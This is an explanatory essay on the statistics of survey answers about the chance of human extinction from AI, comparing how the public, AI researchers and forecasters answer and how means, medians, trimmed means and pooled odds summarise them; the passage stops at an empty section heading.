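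The mean is steadier in these cases because it depends mostly on the people with the highest answers, some of whom may have no idea what the chance is. The format could change their answers too, since someone who sees "1 in 2" next to a coin flip may realise that it isn't the same as not knowing. If four of the five people in the bottom row switched to 1 in 1,000, the mean in the 1-in-X format would drop from 3.4% to 1.4%. So if the mean barely changes between formats, that may only be because the same few people gave the same uninformative answer in both.

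Researchers also have to convert 1-in-X answers to probabilities before averaging them. The mean of 1 in 2 and 1 in 30 million is just over 25%, but averaging the two values of X would give a chance of about 1 in 15 million.

### The spread on a logarithmic scale

The reanalysis took the base-10 logarithm of each answer in the tournament's data before measuring the spread. On this scale, the public's answers about AI were about as spread out for 2030 as for 2100. The interquartile range was much wider for AI than for nuclear war or natural causes of extinction, but the standard deviation was almost the same for all of them.

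The treatment of zeros could explain that odd combination. An answer of 0 has no logarithm, so the reanalysis plotted zeros as 1 in a quadrillion (1 in 10¹⁵), though it notes that these respondents might have given a much higher or lower number if forced to choose a nonzero one. It left the zeros out of the standard deviation but kept them in the interquartile range.

In the ten invented answers from earlier (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 100), the 25th percentile is 1% and the 75th is 50%, so the interquartile range is 1.7 orders of magnitude. If one of the people who answered 1 had answered 0 instead, the 25th percentile would be 0. Counting zeros as 1 in a quadrillion would then make the interquartile range 14.7 orders of magnitude, and counting them as 1 in a billion would make it 8.7. The standard deviation of the logarithms, excluding zeros, would fall slightly, from 0.72 to 0.64.

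The interquartile range therefore jumps when more than a quarter of the answers are 0, and the size of the jump depends on the number the analyst substitutes for 0. If slightly more than a quarter of the public answered 0 for AI and slightly less than a quarter did so for nuclear war, opinion about AI would look far more divided than opinion about nuclear war, even if the answers were otherwise alike.

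A 1-in-X blank rules out answers of zero, because no finite X makes the chance 0. But people who think extinction is impossible then have to make up a large number. One may write a million and another a trillion, so their answers would differ by six orders of magnitude even though they hold the same view.

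## How AI researchers' and forecasters' answers are distributed

The AI researchers' answers are skewed like the public's, and their mean was about three times as high as their median of 5%. Grace and colleagues report these results for the three versions of the extinction question in October 2023:

| Chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | Answers | Mean | Standard deviation | Median | Interquartile range |
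|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 16.2% | 23 points | 5% | 19 points |
| From human inability to control advanced AI | 661 | 19.4% | 26 points | 10% | 29 points |
| From future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 22.2 points | 5% | 19.9 points |

On the first version, the upper half of the researchers must have given an average answer between 27% and 32%. The same calculation put the average for the upper half of the American public between 41% and 52%.

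AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said results were coming soon, but Kestin and Soares still used the 2023 figures as their expert benchmark in March 2026. Researchers' opinions may have changed a good deal since 2023.

### Heaps at 0 and 5

Grace and colleagues do not report how many researchers answered exactly 0, 1, 5, 10 or 50 to the extinction questions. Other published figures show that researchers' answers also cluster on such numbers, at least at the low end.

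The best evidence that answers cluster at 0% comes from the 2022 survey. Machine learning (ML) researchers were asked to imagine AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among five possible outcomes for humanity. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that 25% gave a 0% chance to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", 48% gave it at least 10%, and 27% gave it something in between.

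The share of researchers who answered 0 is about twice the 13% of American adults who did so in June 2023, but the format probably encouraged zeros. Researchers' probabilities for the five outcomes had to total 100%, so someone who thought the worst outcome had a one-in-a-million chance would have had to make the other four add up to 99.9999%.

The upper tail of researchers' answers also grew between 2016 and 2022. *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (AI Impacts, 2023) reports that 9% gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 50%, up from 3%. Those 9% contributed at least 4.5 percentage points to the 2022 mean of 14%, while the median was 5%.

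In 2023, 57.8% of researchers gave the worst outcome a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave it at least 10%. About 20% therefore gave a figure from 5% to just under 10%, and most of them presumably answered exactly 5%. Answers to the extinction questions also cluster at 5%. AI Impacts notes that the 45th percentile and the median of those answers are both 5%, so at least one answer in twenty was exactly 5%.

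This clustering of answers makes the median a poor guide to changes in opinion. Between 2022 and 2023, the share of researchers who gave the worst outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median was 5% in both years, as it had been in 2016.

The interquartile ranges suggest which other numbers were popular. If the median is 5% and the range is 19 points wide, the 25th percentile is between 0% and 5% and the 75th is between 19% and 24%. The only pair of common answers that fits is 1% and 20%. Similarly, 1% and 30% fit the version about control, and 0.1% and 20% fit the version limited to the next 100 years. If so, about a quarter of the researchers given that last version answered 0.1% or less. Decimals seem to have been more common than in the 2018 public survey, where 4% of respondents gave a figure between 0% and 1% for the same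 period.

These figures don't show how many researchers answered 50% because they had no idea. Researchers do sometimes give focal answers, such as 0%, 50% or 100%, for reasons other than belief. When Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI progress would have been with half the funding, computing power or other inputs, they got more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspected that some researchers had misunderstood the question.

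### Two camps of experts

Some of the spread reflects real disagreement. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning or AI safety and sorted their views into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a tool that humans can control, and they tended to know less about AI safety research. People in the second see future AI as an agent that humans may not be able to control. A mixture of these two groups could produce many answers near 0 and a long upper tail.

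However, Field asked people how much they agreed with statements rather than asking for probabilities, and the two groups overlap. In the sample, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both.

### Objections to the researchers' figures

Only 15% of the researchers contacted took part in the 2023 survey, and those worried about AI may have been more likely to respond. AI Impacts replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that most participants were offered $50. It also found that respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines had a median estimate of 5%, the same as the whole group.

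This is a good defence of the median but a weaker one of the mean. About 10% of respondents said they had given the subject a great deal of thought. In an extreme case, all of them took part because they were worried, and their average answer was 50%. Removing them would then lower the mean on the first version from 16.2% to 12.4%. The median would fall no lower than the old 45th percentile, which is still 5%.

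Grace and colleagues also compared samples of respondents and nonrespondents. Researchers in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, and researchers in Asia were 84% as likely. More answers from Asia would probably have raised the estimates, since researchers who had studied there as undergraduates gave a median estimate of 10%, compared with 5% for those who had studied in Europe or North America.

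Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to respond, but this seems to have had little effect on the results. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 59% of them put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more, close to the 57.8% for all respondents. Among respondents with at least 20 years in their field, the share was 48%, so that group's median was below 5%.

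Of the 2,778 participants, 2,637 (95%) answered a question about extinction. Only 655 gave a figure for the next 100 years because AI Impacts randomly assigned participants to one of three versions of the question. Even if the people who dropped out or skipped the question were the least concerned, there were too few of them to move the median off 5%.

The question's wording is a more serious problem for comparisons with the public. AI Impacts acknowledges that nobody can tell how the researchers' probability divides between literal extinction and permanent disempowerment. Some participants mentioned outcomes other than extinction in their written comments, so a question about extinction alone might have produced lower figures.

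AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that researchers who answered 5% meant something far smaller, though many members of the public may have done so before they saw the 1-in-X format. A researcher whose real guess was 0.0001% and who wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0 or 1. Many researchers also gave answers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as attempts to express a tiny chance. AI Impacts would not be surprised if many of the answers of 0 and 1 stood for tiny fractions of a percent, but correcting them would not change the median and would barely change the mean.

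The argument about whole numbers is plausible, but the public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5% before it fell to 1 in 15 million. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply somewhat to researchers, though researchers' training with numbers might reduce it.

They also point out that people who had thought more about the subject gave higher estimates, with a median of 9% against 5% for those who had thought less. One would expect the opposite if reflecting on rare events led people to much lower numbers. But they note that people may think about the subject because they are already worried. One of the paper's tables also overstates the difference. It shows 71% of those who had thought most giving an extremely bad outcome a probability above 10%, which is impossible if their median was 5%, as another table reports.

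### The tournament's experts and superforecasters

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, 29 AI experts gave a median probability of 3% for human extinction from AI by 2100, and 88 superforecasters gave a median of 0.38%. The ratio between the two groups' medians was much larger for earlier dates. Hadshar reports that the AI experts' median was 0.02% for 2030, about 200 times the superforecasters' median, and 1.1% for 2050, about 37 times the superforecasters' median.

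The spread within each group was larger still. In the reanalysis of the tournament's data, the highest superforecaster estimate for 2100 is 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. Since no probability can exceed 100%, the lowest must have been 1 in 100 billion or less. This comparison leaves out the superforecasters who answered exactly 0. It also depends on only two people, so it exaggerates how far apart typical superforecasters were.

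The AI experts' answers for 2100 were closer together. Apart from two much lower estimates, they were spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about 0.1% to nearly 100%. Answers spread perfectly evenly on that scale from 0.1% to 100% would have a median of 3.2% and a mean of 14.5%. A group with a median near 3% can therefore have a mean close to that of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey, although the experts' actual answers fit this pattern only loosely.

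One extreme answer can also pull the mean far above the median. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2030 was 0.0001%, but one of them gave 21.9% in the first round. In a group of 88, that answer alone raises the mean to at least about 0.25%, roughly 2,500 times the median.

The median depends on which experts are counted, because there are so few of them. Among the 21 AI experts who also completed a survey after the tournament, the median tournament forecast was 2%, not 3%. The institute also rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts. The five AI experts who did this best had a median forecast of 0.24%, but five people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

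The experts were not a random sample of their fields either. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, readers noted that about 42% of experts across all subjects had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Many people in that movement consider extinction from AI an urgent problem. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One reader suggested that experts willing to spend months on such an unusual project may also be more open to unusual ideas about extinction.

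The forecasters' records so far do not show which median is more reliable. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. But across all the short-term questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and accuracy had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk.

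### Comparing the same statistic

With the researchers' mean, the American public's figures can be compared with theirs in all four ways. These ratios use the first version of the researchers' question:

| Comparison | Public | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public mean with researchers' median | 26% | 5% | 5.2 |
| Median with median | 15% | 5% | 3 |
| Mean with mean | 26% | 16.2% | 1.6 |
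| Public median with researchers' mean | 15% | 16.2% | 0.9 |

The public's figure is about 10 percentage points higher than the researchers' if both are means or both are medians, but 21 points higher if the public's mean is compared with the researchers' median. Comparing the public's median with the researchers' mean, as in the last row, makes the researchers look slightly more worried than the public.

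The ratio of 3 is approximate. It would be 2 if the median of the public's raw answers was 10%, and 4 if it was 20%.

The two surveys took place four months apart, but their questions had different deadlines and covered different outcomes. The version of the researchers' question limited to 100 years is closer to the public's deadline of 2100. Using that version, the public's mean estimate is 1.8 times the researchers' mean, and its median is 3 times theirs. The gap would probably have been wider if researchers had estimated extinction alone.

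The tournament avoids most of these differences because the institute asked the public, the experts and the superforecasters the same question in the same year. When members of the public answered in percent, their median was 2%, which is about five times the superforecasters' median and two thirds of the AI experts'.

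## Two comparisons of lay and expert answers from 2025 and 2026

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, the book's co-author and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that sufficiently advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments. The audience answered a short survey before and after the event, and Kestin and Soares compared the answers from before the event with those AI researchers gave in 2023.

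Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range and the mean was 50.5%. The researchers' median was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. Kestin and Soares compared median with median and mean with mean, so mixing the two does not explain the gap. But their audience chose from seven ranges, while the researchers typed their own numbers.

### Turning ranges into numbers

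To calculate a mean, Kestin and Soares replaced each range with its midpoint:

| Range | Description shown to the audience | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Very unlikely or impossible | 2.5% |
| 5–20% | Unlikely | 12.5% |
| 20–40% | Possible but unlikely | 30% |
| 40–60% | Roughly a coin flip | 50% |
| 60–80% | More likely than not | 70% |
| 80–95% | Very likely | 87.5% |
| Above 95% | Near certain | 97.5% |

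Estimates of 41% and 59% both count as 50%. Many round numbers also fall on a boundary between two answer ranges. Someone whose estimate is 20% can choose either 5–20% or 20–40%, and will count as 12.5% or 30%.

These errors cannot explain the gap between the means. Every range lies within 10 points of its midpoint, so the mean of the underlying beliefs must have been between 40.5% and 60.5%. Even the lower figure is two and a half times the researchers' mean.

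The median is less reliable, because the median of 89 midpoints can take only seven values. After the event it rose from 50% to 70%, while the mean rose by only 6.4 points, to 56.9%. The share of people who chose 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. The median belief could in principle have moved only from 59% to 61%, because crossing a boundary is recorded as a jump to the next midpoint. Kestin and Soares give the ranges in their results but mention only the 50% and 70% medians in their abstract and conclusion.

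Counting every answer below 5% as 2.5% probably has little effect on the results for an audience with such high estimates, but it would greatly change the results of most surveys of the public. For example, the graduates whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million would have had a median of 2.5% both times with this method.

Ranges also affect the comparison with researchers, who typed their answers. If Kestin and Soares had sorted those answers into the same seven ranges, the researchers' median would have risen from 5% to 12.5%, the midpoint of the 5–20% range.

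| Comparison | Audience | Researchers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published medians | 50% | 5% | 10 |
| Medians with both groups in ranges | 50% | 12.5% | 4 |
| Published means | 50.5% | 16.2% | 3.1 |

The researchers' mean would change much less. At most 45% of them answered below 5%, so counting all of those answers as 2.5% would add at most 1.1 points. If a fifth of them answered exactly 5%, counting those answers as 12.5% would add another 1.5 points. Some higher answers would rise and others would fall.

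The list of options may also have influenced people's answers, as such lists did in earlier surveys. Its middle option, 40–60%, is a natural choice for someone with no view. Experiments on health risks suggest that fewer people answer 50% to mean "I have no idea" when they can see a list of options, but describing the middle option as "roughly a coin flip" may lead more people to choose it for that reason.

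Kestin and Soares asked people how confident they were, on a five-point scale that started at "Not at all confident (pure guess)". The mean before the event was 2.72, but they did not report confidence separately for people who chose 40–60%. If those people called their answers guesses more often than everyone else did, the middle range probably contained many answers from people with no view.

### Who answered at Harvard

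Kestin and Soares give several reasons for the large gap between the audience and the researchers. The audience had chosen to attend an event with a provocative title about AI and extinction. Audience members were also asked to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their estimates, while the researchers were given no such instruction. The surveys were more than two years apart, and AI had advanced considerably in that time. Kestin and Soares add that audience members may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after the talk, but this would not affect the answers used in the comparison with the researchers.

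Many of the attendees were not typical lay respondents. About 47% said they had already heard or read a great deal about the arguments or knew them at "expert level", while only 18% had heard little or nothing. However, people who knew more did not give significantly higher or lower estimates before the event.

Another 40 people completed only the first survey, and Kestin and Soares left them out of the comparison with researchers. They needed matched answers to measure how people changed their minds, but not to compare the audience's initial views with the researchers'. In the most extreme case, if all 40 had chosen "Under 5%", the mean for all 129 people would have been 35.6% and the median would have fallen below 40%. A table of how many of the 129 people chose each range would have shown how much the exclusion changed the results. Kestin and Soares instead drew smoothed curves for the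 matched participants, which make seven possible answers look like a continuous distribution.

### A panel with the same questions for everyone

The Forecasting Research Institute gives experts, superforecasters and the public the same questions to avoid differences in format. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025 and runs a survey about once a month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first three surveys drew on 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the American public. The experts were computer scientists, economists, people working in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy.

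Most of the public group had been especially engaged participants in the institute's earlier research. They spent a median of 29 minutes on each survey, compared with about four minutes for the Rethink Priorities poll in 2023. Murphy and colleagues weighted the group's answers to match the US population by age, gender, race, income, education and party. This weighting doesn't correct for the group's unusual diligence, so its members may give fewer careless answers than most Americans would.

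The institute also excluded anyone who averaged both under 15 minutes per survey and under ten words per written explanation, which removed 35 members of the public and two experts. If a percentage below 0 or above 100 got past the survey's checks, the institute changed it to 0 or 100. The panel's data-cleaning rules treat an answer of 0 like any other valid answer.

### A share of votes reported as a probability

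The panel's first survey described scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems can match or surpass the best human workers. The survey then asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the launch report of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

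Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, pointed out that the question asks for a share of votes, not a probability. Two people who expect 30% of panelists to choose the slow scenario will both answer 30, even if one is 51% confident in that forecast and the other is 99% confident. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote does not mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

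The institute accepted the criticism. By 2 December it had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

An example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert also expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% otherwise.

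1. The average share the expert should expect is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.
2. The most likely share is 20%, because progress will probably not be rapid. This is also the median of the expert's forecast.
3. The panel scores such answers by squared error, which rewards people for giving their average expectation. The best answer is therefore 36%, although the expert sees only a 23% chance of rapid progress.

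The best answer would equal the expert's own probability of rapid progress if the expert were sure that every panelist would recognise rapid progress when it happened and that none would see it when it hadn't. Few people are likely to do this calculation during a long survey. titotal suspects that many respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted to misreading the question. The new wording describes the question correctly, but nobody knows how many respondents answered the question as it was asked.

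The institute asked about votes because it can count how many panelists say progress was rapid and reward accurate forecasts, even if people in 2030 disagree about whether it was. Karger also argued that asking about other people's judgments can separate a stubborn person's own view from what the panel will say. titotal replied that one question cannot do this, because someone who answers 50% may think rapid progress has an even chance and trust the panel to recognise it, or may think the panelists will answer at random. titotal proposed first asking for each person's own probability, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score.

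The mistake affected one of 18 questions, and titotal did not think it undermined the rest of the report, but it does affect a comparison between the public and experts. The public's mean answer for the rapid scenario was 26% (median 23%), and the experts' was 23% (median 20%). Murphy and colleagues presented this as the public giving rapid progress a higher chance than experts did, in contrast to its lower expectations on most other questions. The public may instead have expected the same progress as the experts but thought the panelists would be quicker to call it rapid.

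Murphy and colleagues handled the statistics well. They used means for this question because each person's three percentages had to add up to 100, so the means also add up to 100, while the medians may not. For example, if three people each put 100% on a different scenario, the mean for every scenario is 33.3% and the median is 0%. They also gave the medians and interquartile ranges in footnotes, so readers can compare the two groups on either statistic.

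### The panel's 2026 survey on major risks

From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the panel answered questions about catastrophes. The Forecasting Research Institute kept the threshold from its 2022 tournament, so an AI catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity within five years. Experts estimated the chance of this under slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. For two of the dates, the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also gives expert estimates that are not tied to a scenario.

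| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | No scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 2% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | Not given |

The figures for slow and rapid progress are medians. The institute describes the difference between them as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the ratio for 2030 is 12.5. The launch survey's 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress are not suitable weights for combining the two scenarios into one estimate for 2100, because they are predicted shares of votes. Medians also cannot generally be combined this way.

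These figures can only set an upper limit on the chance of extinction, because extinction within five years would also kill more than 10% of humanity. If every expert answered consistently, their median for such an extinction by 2050 would be at most 2%. The institute compared the experts' 0.3% and 2% with a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades, which it attributed to Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Since extinction is the narrower event, the disagreement would be at least as large if both estimates were about extinction.

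The survey also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 35% for the public, 62% for experts and 70% for superforecasters. In other surveys, however, the public usually gives higher estimates of extinction than experts do.

One possible reason is that the public expects less from AI. In the first three surveys, it predicted less progress than experts in 71% of the 68 forecasts that Murphy and colleagues compared. Another possible reason is that people with little practice in forecasting give answers too close to the middle of the scale, which would make their estimates too high for rare events and too low for likely ones. The public's median for an AI catastrophe would help separate these explanations. If it was above the experts' median, low expectations of AI could not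 be the only reason. The institute's summary of the results discusses only the experts' medians for that question.

The summary also leaves out means, interquartile ranges and the number of people who answered 0. Experts' medians below 1% suggest that many of them used decimals, but readers cannot tell whether the public did too. The panel's scoring gives people little reason to be precise about such small chances. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Someone who believes 0.0001% but answers 1% raises their expected penalty by only about 0.0001, compared with 0.01 for someone who believes 50% but answers 60%.

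Each person gave several answers, so the institute divided each expert's probability of an AI catastrophe by the same expert's probability of a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed 67% of the total risk by 2100 to AI in a world with rapid progress, and roughly 30% in a world with slow progress. This method is better than dividing one group median by another, because the two medians may come from different people. It does not work for anyone who answered 0 for all causes, and the summary does not explain how the institute handled such answers. The same calculation for the public would show how many people gave AI a higher probability than all causes together.

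## Which summary of lay answers can be set beside an expert median

After its 2023 poll, Rethink Priorities compared the American public's answers with some well-known estimates of the risk. These ranged from 2% (the computer scientist Scott Aaronson) to over 90% (the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky), and included AI researchers' median of around 5–10%. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public was not obviously out of step with researchers who worry about AI. But the public's most common answer, about 1%, is below every one of those estimates, while its median of 15% and mean of 26% are both above the researchers' median.

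Which figure to use depends on what it is for. A journalist may want to describe the typical American, while an analyst may want to combine many opinions into one forecast. A politician may only want to know how many voters are seriously alarmed.

### The candidates on ten answers

Besides the mean and the median, analysts use several other summaries. A *trimmed mean* leaves out equal numbers of the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest. To combine answers using the *geometric mean of odds*, an analyst converts the *n* probabilities to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the *n*th root, and turns the result *o* back into a probability, *o*/(1 + *o*). This is equivalent to averaging the logarithms of the odds. Analysts can also report percentiles, or the share of people whose answers are above some threshold.

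The table shows each summary calculated for the ten invented answers from the start (0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 50 and 100), then recalculated after two small changes.

| Statistic | All ten answers | 100 changed to 20 | Both 50s dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 23.7% | 15.7% | 17.1% |
| Trimmed mean (one answer off each end) | 17.1% | 13.4% | 6.2% |
| Median | 7.5% | 7.5% | 3% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9.4% | 4.3% | 5.6% |
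| Share answering 10% or more | 50% | 50% | 38% |
| Share answering 50% or more | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| 25th and 75th percentiles | 1% and 50% | 1% and 20% | 0.5% and 15% |

Answers of 0 and 100 have to be replaced to calculate the geometric mean, and the table uses 0.1% and 99.9%. The trimmed mean of all ten answers happens to match the mean without the 50s because each leaves out two answers that add up to 100.

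Changing one answer from 100 to 20 lowers the geometric mean by more than half, a larger relative drop than in the arithmetic mean. The median limits the effect of someone answering 100 as a joke, but does little to limit the effect of people answering 50 because they have no idea.

### The median and the majority

In letters to the journal *Nature*, the statistician Francis Galton (1907) argued that a group settling on a number should use the median, because "every other estimate is condemned in advance by a majority of the voters". Seven of the ten invented respondents would think the mean of 23.7% too high. Five would think the median of 7.5% too high, and five would think it too low.

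*Statistical Investigations*, a chapter of Karl Pearson's biography of Galton, records Galton's complaint that the average "gives a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness". Galton was working with 787 guesses at the weight of an ox at a livestock show and, according to the chapter, thought that the sixpenny entry fee and the hope of a prize had kept practical jokers away. People who take online surveys earn the same fee whatever number they type, so the complaint applies more strongly to their answers.

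Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, add that nobody can pull the median towards their own view by exaggerating. Suppose one of the two people who answered 50 types 100 instead to raise the published figure. The mean rises from 23.7% to 28.7%, but the median stays the same.

The median also depends only on the order of the answers, so converting them to another scale doesn't change which answer is in the middle. Excluding zeros, the 2022 tournament's forecasts of extinction from AI by 2100 had a median equivalent to a risk of 0.0129% a year. Over 78 years that comes to about 1%, the same as the median of the original forecasts. The mean annual risk was 0.12%, or about 9% over 78 years. This is higher than the mean of the original forecasts, so the mean depends on whether the analyst averages before or after the conversion.

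Statisticians have usually preferred the mean for carefully recorded measurements because, as *Life and Letters of Francis Galton* notes, the median has a larger probable error. In bell-shaped data, the median needs about 57% more observations to be as precise as the mean. Lay estimates of extinction are nothing like bell-shaped, so this is a weak objection to using their median.

A more serious problem is that the median answer may be far from the truth. Dietrich and List prove that a group's median becomes ever more likely to be exactly right as the group grows, if its members judge independently and are similarly competent. They count a person as competent if he or she has a better than even chance of not overestimating the true value and a better than even chance of not underestimating it. The college graduates whose median fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million cannot have met this condition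 in both formats. Whatever the true probability is, at least half of them overestimated it in percent or at least half underestimated it in the 1-in-X format. A larger sample would not have removed this error. An analyst who knows the direction and size of such a bias can correct for it by using a different percentile, but nobody knows them for estimates of extinction risk.

### The mean as a pooled forecast

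The mean has an exact interpretation that the median lacks. In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which way of combining probabilities is correct in which situation. In one of their examples, a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30% chance of being true if the speaker means the English city and an 80% chance if the speaker means the one in Massachusetts. If both readings are equally likely, the claim has a 55% chance of being true, which is the mean of the two probabilities.

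The same reasoning applies to people. Suppose one of the ten respondents has the right probability, the other nine add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which one to trust. The pooled probability is then 23.7%. An essay called *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the mean for this reason and because decisions usually depend linearly on probabilities. If one expert puts the probability of a disaster at 3% and another at 0.01% or less, anyone deciding how much to spend on prevention should care mainly about the possibility that the first expert is right.

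Means also stay consistent when outcomes exclude one another. Suppose three people estimate the chance that AI ends humanity and the chance that something else does:

| | AI | Something else | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1% | 9% | 10% |
| Second person | 9% | 1% | 10% |
| Third person | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 10% |
| Mean | 4% | 4% | 8% |

A survey that reports medians for several causes of extinction may look inconsistent even if every respondent's figures add up, because medians, unlike means, do not necessarily add up to the total.

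This advantage disappears when an estimate is the product of two probabilities. If one person gives advanced AI a 90% chance and extinction, given advanced AI, a 10% chance, and another person gives 10% and 90%, both sets of answers imply a 9% chance of extinction. But the average answer to each question is 50%, and multiplying these averages gives 25%. Dietrich and List prove that with three or more connected questions, no method of combining answers has all of six properties one might want, including consistent results and equal treatment of respondents. Such inconsistencies are therefore a poor reason on their own to choose one statistic over another.

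The assumption that everyone is equally likely to be right is much harder to defend for a survey of the public. The three highest of the ten answers make up 84% of the total, and two of those are 50s. A comment under the essay gives a similar case, in which nine people say a lottery ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket look like an excellent purchase. Someone replying accepted the example and suggested a trimmed median for questions where a few people are known to be completely wrong.

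If 5% of respondents to the 2023 poll typed 100 as a joke or by mistake, removing their answers would lower the mean from 26% to 22.1%. Nobody has published the number of such answers, so readers cannot tell whether the correction should be zero or several points.

### Trimming the ends

Trimming seems like a sensible compromise because it removes the joke answers and keeps most of the others, but the result depends on how much is trimmed. With one answer removed from each end, the ten invented answers average 17.1%. With two removed from each end they average 14.5%, and with three, 9%. Removing four leaves only the middle pair, whose average is the median, 7.5%. An analyst can therefore get almost any figure between the median and the mean by choosing how much to trim, and should fix the amount before seeing the answers.

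Trimming also affects the two ends unequally when many answers are near 0. If 13% of people answer 0, removing the lowest tenth removes only zeros, which hardly affects the total. Removing the highest tenth can remove sincere estimates of 80% or 90% along with the joke answers. The trimmed mean is therefore lower than the ordinary mean, mostly for reasons other than carelessness, and it still includes most of the answers of 50%. It is useful for checking how much the mean depends on a few people, but it describes neither the typical person nor the whole group.

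### Averaging the odds

Many forecasters prefer the geometric mean of odds. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), a study of how to combine language models' forecasts, reports that its supporters regard it as the standard when judgments are independent and well calibrated. (A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.)

The analysis by Tammet and colleagues casts doubt on the part about independence. Suppose two people start from a 50% chance, look at separate evidence, and each arrive at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. Together their evidence justifies odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 94%, but the geometric mean of their answers is still 80%. Tammet and colleagues find that the geometric mean is exactly right in other situations, such as when both people repeat the same evidence.

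Forecasting researchers often deal with this by *extremizing*, or pushing the pooled probability away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that a small push is more likely to help than to hurt for a closely related average of forecasts from people with different amounts of information. A strong push, such as squaring the pooled odds, would turn the 9.4% for the ten invented answers into 1.1%. But the adjustment makes sense only if people hold different pieces of the relevant information. Most people have seen much the same headlines about AI, so their agreement is weak grounds for greater confidence.

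The mean loses information in very low estimates, whether or not the estimates are independent. Averaging 10% with 0.1% gives 5.05%, and averaging 10% with one in a billion gives 5%, so good evidence for the much lower figure barely changes the result. In a simulation described under the essay on averaging probabilities, simulated experts watched the same evidence unfold and stopped at different times. Those who stopped later usually had more extreme and better-informed estimates, and averaging the log odds did better than averaging the probabilities.

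An extreme number is much weaker evidence of knowledge when it comes from a lay respondent. A 0 may be a rounded 2%, and 1 in 30 million may reflect the examples on the screen. On the log-odds scale, there is no limit to how much such answers can influence the result. The ten invented answers pool to 9.4% if 0 is counted as 0.1%, to 2.5% if it is counted as one in a million, and to 0.7% if it is counted as one in a billion. Leaving out the zeros and the 100 gives 9.6%, but discards the answers of the three people with the most definite views.

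In 2023, 13% of Americans answered 0. Reading their answers as one in a million instead of 0.1% would also divide the public's pooled odds by about 2.5, and reading them as one in a billion would divide the odds by 6. Since the public's mean was 1.6 times the researchers', an analyst could reverse the order of two groups this close by treating their zeros differently.

Expert data have the same problem on a smaller scale. Seven of 163 forecasters in the 2022 tournament answered exactly 0 for extinction from AI, and six of the seven were superforecasters. Without those zeros, the geometric mean of odds was 0.0055% a year, less than half the median and about 1/22 of the mean.

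### Shares and percentiles

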